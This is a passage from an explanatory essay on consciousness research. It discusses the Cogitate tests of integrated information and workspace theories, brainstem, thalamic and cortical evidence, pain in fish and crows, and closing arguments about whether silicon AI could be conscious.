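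IIT's advocates can argue that 12 electrodes were too few to detect lasting synchrony with V1 and V2. Ferrante and colleagues accept that sampling might explain the result, but they consider their study the best test so far. MEG, which does not depend on where surgeons place electrodes, did not show the synchrony either. IIT's advocates have kept the prediction for the animal experiments. They can also point out that the 2026 protocol counts Cogitate's findings on location and duration in IIT's favour, while workspace theory gets only partial support, from the findings on connectivity.

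### From recordings to constitution

The Cogitate experimenters recorded brain activity without disabling any of it, and the participants could see all the pictures. Their positive results therefore show where and when some activity accompanied seeing. Posterior activity that lasts as long as a picture might be the experience, a prerequisite for it, or unconscious processing that would continue even if the person missed the picture. Ferrante and colleagues anticipate the objection that they tracked stimulus processing rather than consciousness, and reply that they were trying to refute two theories, not to find the correlate.

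Recordings can refute a claim about constitution without any intervention. If seeing a face consists in a certain process, that process must be under way whenever someone sees a face, so a single clear case of seeing a face without it would refute the claim. However, we have to make three assumptions to find such a case in the Cogitate data.

- **The experience matched the picture.** The memory test shows that people saw the pictures, but not that each experience lasted 1.5 seconds or that people noticed its end. Fallon and Pitts, who both worked on Cogitate, have since argued in The Transmitter against assuming that waking experience is continuous.
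- **The instruments would have detected the process.** This assumption is fairly safe for the missing burst, since the prefrontal electrodes responded strongly when pictures appeared. It is less safe for the missing information about direction, because the study had no recordings from single neurons.
- **The process takes the form in the brain that its advocates expected.** Ferrante and colleagues distinguish each theory's mathematical or computational core from its proposed biology, and they tested only the biology. Someone could give up synchrony as a sign of integrated information and still identify experience with a cause-effect structure.

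IIT also has a difficulty that the agreed criteria did not address. According to IIT, a change in the state of the complex changes the experience. Yet most face-selective electrodes recorded a burst of activity that died away while the face remained in view. IIT's advocates could say that these cells lie outside the complex, that the experience did change after the first moments, or that the theory's units are too coarse for such changes in firing to matter. Each answer would lead to further predictions, but Cogitate did not require them to choose one.

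The results bear on recurrent processing theory, although Victor Lamme, who proposed it, was not one of the theorists in the collaboration. Ferrante and colleagues point out that the theory shares IIT's prediction about posterior decoding, and perhaps its prediction about duration. Both predictions did fairly well, but the predictions of any theory that places visual experience in the visual cortex would have done so too.

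The synchrony results fit Lamme's theory less well, although Ferrante and colleagues treat the prediction of synchrony as more specific to IIT. If seeing a face consists in an exchange of signals between visual areas, the exchange should last as long as the face is seen. Cogitate found lasting activity but only brief connections. This does not refute the theory, because areas might exchange signals without synchronising. But the lasting activity is not evidence of a lasting exchange either, because the eye keeps sending signals forwards while the picture stays on the screen.

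### Follow-up tests

Cogitate's second experiment adds the unseen pictures that the first lacked. Participants play a video game while faces and objects appear in the background, and they notice some and miss others. ARC-COGITATE, the consortium's website, lists separate registrations for the scanner and MEG versions. The consortium has also released its data from the first experiment, so other researchers can now check whether the MEG results depend on the choice of analysis. *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception* (2026) describes the MEG recordings and the electrical recordings made from the scalp at the same time.

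The experiments planned for monkeys and mice will alter brain activity as well as record it. Probes will record from individual neurons while the animals respond to some pictures or sounds and ignore others. On some trials, the experimenters will stimulate the prefrontal cortex electrically in monkeys or silence it with light in mice. The protocol, published in February 2026, contains no results.

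The plan may not separate the theories even if the data are clear. Workspace theory passes the main causal test if disturbing the prefrontal cortex changes how well a decoder can identify the stimulus from the parietal cortex in monkeys, and makes decoding worse in mice. IIT passes if decoding from parietal and sensory areas stays above chance. If accuracy fell but stayed above chance, both would pass. Both could also pass every other test in the plan.

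Brain damage provides another kind of causal evidence. *Ischemic lesions to the inferior frontal cortex slow perceptual switching* (2026) reports that patients with strokes in this region had fewer spontaneous switches between two views of an ambiguous display, even after controlling for effects of reporting. Both this result and the earlier finding that magnetic pulses to the same region slow switching are compatible with the region being only a prerequisite for the new percept. The paper also says that Cogitate suggests frontal activity may be necessary under certain task demands, but recordings alone cannot show necessity.

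### Are the theories being tested at all?

In October 2026 two senior neuroscientists, Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen, argued in a *Neuron* paper, "Have Grand Theories of Consciousness Earned Their Keep?", that these theories have not. Highfield quotes their complaint that a theory's defenders reclassify results that go against it, so that "predictions quietly evolve, and terms become elastic." One of their examples is Cogitate, whose data challenged predictions of both theories but left both largely intact. The workspace camp's revision of its prediction about disappearing pictures fits their complaint well.

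Goodale and Owen prefer careful experiments that start from practical questions. Their main example is Owen's work with a patient in a vegetative state. He asked her to imagine playing tennis or walking around her home, and her brain responded as healthy people's brains do. No grand theory had predicted this, and it changed how doctors think about such patients. But the experiment establishes that a patient is conscious by showing that she can understand and follow instructions. It was not designed to find out what her experience consisted in, or whether someone who could not follow instructions might also be conscious. Theories can also have practical uses, as IIT did when it inspired a measure that helps doctors assess unresponsive patients.

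The consortium draws on the philosopher Imre Lakatos to answer the charge that its theories cannot fail. On his view, scientists rarely abandon a theory after one failed prediction, and they may reasonably revise its less central parts. He judges such revisions by whether they lead to new predictions that succeed. By this standard, it is too early to judge the new version of workspace theory. Anil Seth, quoted by Highfield, thinks Cogitate was worthwhile because it forced both theories into sharper focus. Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025), in *Consciousness science*, want researchers, after decades of looking mainly for correlates, to put more effort into developing and testing theories, including through adversarial collaborations.

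*Methodological issues in consciousness research* (2025) points out that researchers often cite a finding as evidence for their theory without an independent check that the theory predicts or explains it. Better experiments alone would not solve this problem. Adversarial collaboration helps, because rivals and neutral researchers examine each prediction before they see any data. Even so, the consortium had to rely largely on the theorists to say what their theories implied. For example, nobody has derived the prediction of lasting synchrony from a calculation of Φ for real cortex.

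*Beyond Cortical Signatures* traces the problem to what researchers choose to measure. When several theories make the same prediction, testing it affects all of them and cannot show which is right. In a sample of ten theories about what makes particular contents conscious, six explicitly predicted some signature in the cortex, and three more did so on a reasonable interpretation. The review recommends looking for measurements on which theories make opposite predictions. The sample was not meant to represent the field, and some of the suggested measurements come from the review authors' own theory.

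Some theorists doubt that one theory has to win. Storm, Klink and colleagues (2024), who have differing theoretical commitments, argue in *An integrative, multiscale view on neural theories of consciousness* that many theories address different aspects or levels of consciousness and are partly compatible. They may be right about much of the biology, since feedback within the visual cortex and broadcasting to other areas can both occur when someone sees a face. But the theories' claims about constitution conflict. When people miss a figure during the attentional blink, Lamme says that they experienced it and Dehaene says that they did not. To settle that disagreement, experimenters would need a sign of experience that both accept. Cogitate's first experiment avoided the problem by using only pictures that everyone could see.

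## From what human brains need to what any conscious system needs

The theories tested in the Cogitate experiments place human experience mainly in the cortex, yet a small injury far below the cortex can put a person in a coma. The brainstem joins the brain to the spinal cord and helps regulate breathing, heart rate, and sleep and waking. *A human brain network derived from coma-causing brainstem lesions* (Fischer, 2016) compared 12 brainstem injuries that had caused a coma with 24 that had not. Ten of the 12 coma-causing injuries had damaged one small area in the upper part of the pons, which is the middle section of the brainstem, but only one of the other 24 had (Neuroscience News, *Insight Into the 'Seat of Human Consciousness'*).

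Snider, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *Cortical lesions causing loss of consciousness are anticorrelated with the dorsal brainstem*, looked for a comparable spot in the cortex and found none. They studied 171 veterans with penetrating head wounds from the Vietnam War, of whom 64 had stayed conscious, 91 had lost consciousness for less than a day and 16 for longer. Large wounds and wounds on the left side were more likely to cause unconsciousness, but no particular location was linked to it. The best predictor was how strongly activity in the damaged area normally falls when activity in the back of the brainstem rises, which the researchers estimated from scans of 1,000 healthy people. The stronger this tendency, the more likely the damage was to cause unconsciousness. Army medical staff had counted men as unconscious if they seemed so and did not respond to commands, so strictly the study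 is about responsiveness.

Most researchers regard the area in the pons as a background condition for experience, though it would be one of the brain's best-supported constituents of experience if being needed were enough to make something a constituent. Dolan (2026) reports in *Neuroscientists propose a surprising new home for consciousness* that critics complain the leading theories treat the brainstem mainly as a power supply for the cortex. But when damage to MT ends the experience of movement, researchers often take activity in MT to be part of that experience.

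### What could justify the different verdicts

Researchers usually justify leaving activity in the pons out of the correlate of any particular content by appealing to specificity. Damage to the pons removes all content at once, while damage to MT removes only one kind.

Activity in the pons could still be part of the experience. If all experiences share a constituent, such as whatever makes them conscious, losing it would end them all. We should therefore expect a coma after a pontine injury whether the pons only enables experience or contributes something that every experience contains. We cannot determine which by comparing experiences with different contents because, as Klein and colleagues pointed out, the comparison cancels out whatever the experiences have in common.

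Replaceability might be a better test. If something else could take over the brainstem's job of arousing the cortex, and experience returned, the brainstem would look more like a prerequisite for experience than a part of it. In 2020 Michelle Redinbaugh and colleagues tried something close to this in anaesthetised macaques. They stimulated the central lateral nucleus, a small part of the thalamus that helps arouse the cortex, with 50 electrical pulses a second. The monkeys opened their eyes and moved their faces and limbs, and their cortical activity became more like that of waking animals. The effects wore off when the stimulation stopped.

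The current evidently had some of the effects that signals from the brainstem normally have. But the researchers had not silenced the brainstem, so the experiment does not show that a cortex could support experience without it. The monkeys also could not report whether they were experiencing anything.

Even successful replacement would not settle whether the replaced structure was a constituent of consciousness or a prerequisite for it, since a constituent can be redundant. *Advances in understanding and treating disorders of consciousness caused by brainstem injury* attributes coma to combined damage to a network of arousal centres, not to damage to any one of them. After experimenters cut off the blood supply to part of the brainstem in animals, recovery was associated with stronger connections between the arousal centres and other subcortical structures. Several structures can apparently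 support arousal together, but this is equally possible whether they are constituents or prerequisites.

Whether brain activity is part of an experience or only a background condition for it also depends on which experience we mean. In *Three types of phenomenal consciousness*, Newen and Montemayor (2025) count basic arousal as a form of consciousness in its own right and argue that the leading theories neglect it or explain it poorly. If they are right, brainstem activity might be part of the experience of being aroused but only a background condition for seeing a face.

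### The thalamus as a gate

Most work on the thalamus concerns global states. Fang, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Human high-order thalamic nuclei gate conscious perception through the thalamofrontal loop*, asked whether the thalamus also helps determine what people see from one moment to the next. They studied five patients who already had electrodes in their brains as part of treatment for chronic headaches. The patients looked for a pattern so faint that they saw it on only some trials, and moved their eyes to indicate whether they had seen it. The experimenters recorded from the thalamus and the prefrontal cortex during the task.

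Fang and colleagues found that activity in the intralaminar and medial nuclei of the thalamus differed between seen and unseen patterns earlier and more strongly than activity in the prefrontal cortex did. Slow rhythms in these nuclei also seemed to drive a brief synchrony between the thalamus and the prefrontal cortex. They concluded that the nuclei act as a gate for conscious perception.

If the thalamus only lets a signal through, it is a prerequisite for the experience rather than part of it. The early timing of thalamic activity fits this reading, but the activity could also continue into the experience and form part of it. Doctors had placed the electrodes for medical reasons, as PsyPost's *Neuroscientists identify key gatekeeper of human consciousness* notes, so the researchers may have missed other important regions. Comparing the thalamus with the prefrontal cortex cannot show that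 the thalamus becomes active before the visual cortex, where Lamme and Tononi would look for the experience. Because the patients reported on every trial, some of the difference may have come from preparing the report.

The researchers suggest that the cortex adds "the richness of conscious experience", as quoted by the British Psychological Society. That would leave room for a simple experience in the thalamus alone, but the study could not test this because every patient had a working cortex. More recent studies intervene on the human thalamus. *Role of thalamus in human conscious perception* (2025) describes using focused ultrasound in healthy people, and Pantis, Togo and colleagues (2026), in *Electrophysiological Brain Connectivity and Subjective States Evoked by Electrical Stimulation*, stimulated the middle of the thalamus through implanted electrodes. Such interventions, like magnetic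 pulses to the visual cortex, can show that thalamic activity is more than a consequence of seeing, but not whether it is a gate to experience or a constituent of it.

### Children born with almost no cortex

Some researchers think the usual verdicts are backwards. Merker (2007) counted any percept, feeling or impulse, however simple, as conscious if someone experiences it. By that standard, he argued, the upper brainstem can support consciousness without the cortex. Part of his evidence came from children with hydranencephaly, a condition in which fluid replaces most of the cerebral hemispheres before birth. Cottier (2026) recounts in *Have we been looking for consciousness in the wrong place?* that Merker spent a week with several of these children and their families. The children smiled and laughed, fussed and cried, responded differently to familiar people, and preferred certain toys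 and tunes.

One reply is that most such children keep some cortex, which might be enough for what they do. Merker answered that the surviving patches tend to lie in the visual areas at the back of the brain, but the children usually hear better than they see, the opposite of what one would expect if those patches were responsible. This is a good answer for hearing, but it is less helpful for the smiles and preferences, since nobody knows how much cortex those would need.

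Another reply is that the children may respond without experiencing anything, as patients with blindsight appear to do. Starr (2026), in *We May Have Been Looking For The Origin of Consciousness*, reports similar observations of animals whose cortex had been surgically removed, and adds that behaviour alone cannot establish experience. The comparison with blindsight is imperfect because those patients can tell us that they saw nothing, while these children cannot tell us whether they experience anything.

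If the children do have experiences, human beings do not strictly need a full cortex to be conscious. But the children lost theirs before birth, so their brainstems may have developed to do more than other people's. Activity in the cortex could also still be part of experience in people who have one, just as Mckilliam's turbocharger is part of the cars that have one.

The neuropsychologist Mark Solms goes further than Merker in his 2021 book *The Hidden Spring*. He argues that feeling is the basic form of consciousness and arises in the upper brainstem, where the brain keeps track of the body's needs. On his view, arousal itself has a felt quality, so the brainstem does more than keep the rest of the brain awake.

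Surgeons who treat chronic pain have produced effects that fit this idea. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* reports that weak currents through the grey matter at the centre of the midbrain (the top part of the brainstem) and just above it gave patients a sense of warmth, floating and dizziness, and that stronger currents caused anxiety or even panic. But these currents also set off signals in fibres that run to other regions, including fibres that only pass nearby, so the feelings could have depended on activity that the stimulation provoked in the cortex.

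### Why stimulating the cortex seldom hurts

The most recent argument for the brainstem starts from pain. Marshall Devor proposed an early version in 2007, and he and Mark Baron developed it in a 2026 paper in *The Neuroscientist*.

1. When surgeons stimulate sensory areas of the cortex, patients see lights or hear sounds that are not there.
2. Stimulating the cortex almost never causes pain, epileptic seizures in the cortex seldom begin with pain, and damage to the cortex does not abolish it.
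3. So pain probably does not arise in the cortex.
4. Pain is as clear a case of conscious experience as any.
5. So conscious experience probably arises below the cortex, perhaps in the brainstem.

Stimulating the cortex rarely causes pain. In one series of 164 patients, only 60 of 4,160 stimulations did, or about 1.4%. But this figure averages over many sites where nobody would expect to find pain, and stimulating the whole cortex at random would rarely cause experiences of faces either. The painful responses came from a small region that includes the back of the insula, a part of the cortex folded beneath the temporal and frontal lobes. *The Role of the Insular Cortex in Pain* names only one other cortical area where stimulation causes pain, the secondary somatosensory cortex.

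The other observations in the argument also have exceptions. *Somatosensory Auras in Epilepsy* describes patients who had surgery in Montreal for parietal lobe epilepsy. Of the 52 who had bodily sensations at the start of a seizure, 13 reported pain. *Nociceptive Local Field Potentials Recorded from the Human Insula* notes that insula lesions can selectively impair the perception of painful stimuli. Magnetic pulses aimed at the same region had a similar effect in 17 people, who became worse at perceiving painful heat but could still perceive harmless warmth, cold and vibration.

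None of this proves that pain consists in activity in the insula. Dolan mentions a patient who still felt pain after extensive damage to the areas that researchers most often link to it, and the insula also responds to stimuli that aren't painful. Stimulating the insula might hurt because it sends signals to the brainstem. Stimulating other parts of the cortex might not hurt because pain requires a pattern across several areas that a single electrode can't produce. Defenders of workspace theory made a similar argument about the prefrontal cortex. This possibility limits what we can conclude when stimulation fails to evoke an experience.

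The positive evidence for the brainstem also doesn't show whether it constitutes consciousness or only supports it. In 2001 Devor's laboratory injected tiny amounts of an anaesthetic into one small region of rats' brainstems, and the animals became as unresponsive as under general anaesthesia. This shows that a rat needs the region to respond, but that would also be true if the region only kept the cortex awake.

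The proposal is still useful because it gives a second way to interpret every cortical lesion. *Searching in the wrong place* suggests that the cortex streams processed information to a "consciousness generator" that may lie in the brainstem. LM would then have lost the experience of movement because her damaged cortex no longer sent information about movement to the place where experience occurs. The cortex would supply prerequisites for experience, while the brainstem would constitute it. Her symptoms would be the same under either interpretation. The evidence favouring cortical theories is that cortical activity matches the contents of experience in much more detail than anyone has yet found for the brainstem.

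### From human cortex to fish

Suppose, however, that human pain does require the cortex. In 2016 the neuroscientist Brian Key argued from this that fish feel no pain. His article in the journal *Animal Sentience* makes roughly this case:

1. In human beings, feeling pain requires cortex with a certain layered structure, local circuits and long-range connections.
2. Fish have no brain region with these features.
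3. What pain requires in human beings, it requires in fish.
4. Therefore fish do not feel pain.

The evidence for the first premise, where it holds, shows only a local necessity, so the argument needs the third premise to extend it to another class of animals. Key defended the third premise with the principle that structure determines function. He noted that in all vertebrates, smell depends on the same small structures in the olfactory bulb, and swimming or walking depends on rhythm-generating circuits in the spinal cord. If the same function generally depends on the same structure, a fish without the structure for pain should not feel pain.

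These examples support only a presumption. In each, animals inherited a structure and kept using it for the same purpose, but evolution has also produced similar results by different routes. Birds, bats and insects fly with very different wings, and octopuses and humans evolved image-forming eyes separately. To apply the principle to pain, Key would need a reason to think that pain is more like smell than like flight.

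The journal published dozens of commentaries, many of them critical. Anil Seth replied that fish pain cannot and should not be ruled out. Others objected that different structures could perform the same function. Researchers who place pain in the brainstem reject an earlier step in the argument, its claim about humans. *Pain and the evolutionary origins of subjective experience* (2025) proposes that raw consciousness emerged with pain long before the cortex expanded. But inferring from this that fish feel pain also goes beyond the evidence, since a fish could have a similar brainstem without the feature that matters. *When does consciousness arise* (2026) makes a similar inference, suggesting that a fetus may have simple feelings in the third trimester because the relevant subcortical structures mature early.

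### What crows can contribute

Birds are the best test of Key's third premise, because they behave in complex ways without a layered cortex like ours. In 2020 Andreas Nieder, Lysann Wagener and Paul Rinnert published recordings from two carrion crows that had learned to report whether they had seen a faint light. After each trial a coloured cue showed the bird which response meant "yes" and which meant "no". The crow could not plan its movement until the cue appeared, so earlier brain activity could not reflect such a plan.

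The experimenters recorded from single neurons in the nidopallium caudolaterale, a region of the bird's forebrain that functions like the prefrontal cortex. At first the neurons' activity mostly followed the brightness of the light. Later it predicted the crow's answer, even when the crow gave different answers to lights of the same brightness. Nieder and colleagues took this later activity as a sign of sensory consciousness, and concluded that such consciousness does not require a cerebral cortex.

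If the crows were conscious of the light, Key's third premise is false for vision and would need a separate defence for pain. But the recordings do not establish that they were. The late activity could reflect the decision to answer yes, as it could in van Vugt's monkeys. The experiment also relies on the assumption that a crow's answer indicates an experience, which someone who doubts that crows are conscious can reject without disputing the recordings.

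Key could also weaken his requirement to a kind of circuit, whether or not its cells are layered as in the mammalian cortex. Birds may meet that requirement. Another study from 2020 found circuits in the forebrains of pigeons and owls that resemble those of the mammalian cortex, although the cells are not in the same kind of layers. *The autonomic nervous system and the brainstem* describes an earlier comparison by Ann Butler and Rodney Cotterill, who found that birds and mammals share circuitry that Cotterill thought necessary for higher consciousness. Studying human brains cannot show whether fish have such a circuit too.

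If a kind of pain is identical to a type of process, a creature without that process lacks that kind of pain. But we cannot tell from lesions how broadly to describe the process. "Activity in layered cortex", "feedback between forebrain areas" and "global availability" might all describe what a patient has lost, and they have very different implications for whether a fish can feel that kind of pain.

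### Organisation, causal structure and silicon

Theories of consciousness differ on which of these descriptions matters. In workspace theory, consciousness depends on how a system is organised, so a fish, a crow or a machine could be conscious whatever it was made of. In integrated information theory, it depends on the system's physical causal structure. Mammalian cortex is not a requirement in itself in either theory.

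A recent dispute about AI involves the same step from human brains to other systems. In *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be*, Seth, Block and Tononi (2026) conclude that "silicon-based AI is unlikely to be or become conscious." They distinguish intelligence from consciousness, question whether computation is enough for consciousness, and appeal to theories on which the physical substrate matters. The doubt about computation weakens one reason for thinking an AI is conscious, but their conclusion also requires that silicon systems lack something every experience needs. Seth and Tononi have different theories of what that might be. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026), Seth argues that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation, which would exclude computers but not fish. Tononi's theory counts against conventional computers because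 of how their parts affect one another, but it would not exclude silicon wired differently.

Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious by default?*, objects that the article defines intelligence as performing functions of any kind, which is so broad that nothing an AI could do would ever count as evidence of consciousness. He thinks that which functions depend on biological detail is an empirical question, and that any such detail could probably be reproduced in silicon. Experiments could show whether a machine without biological parts can monitor its own states or make information globally available. Whether it would then have experiences depends on whether experience consists in such functions, which is true according to workspace theory but not integrated information theory.
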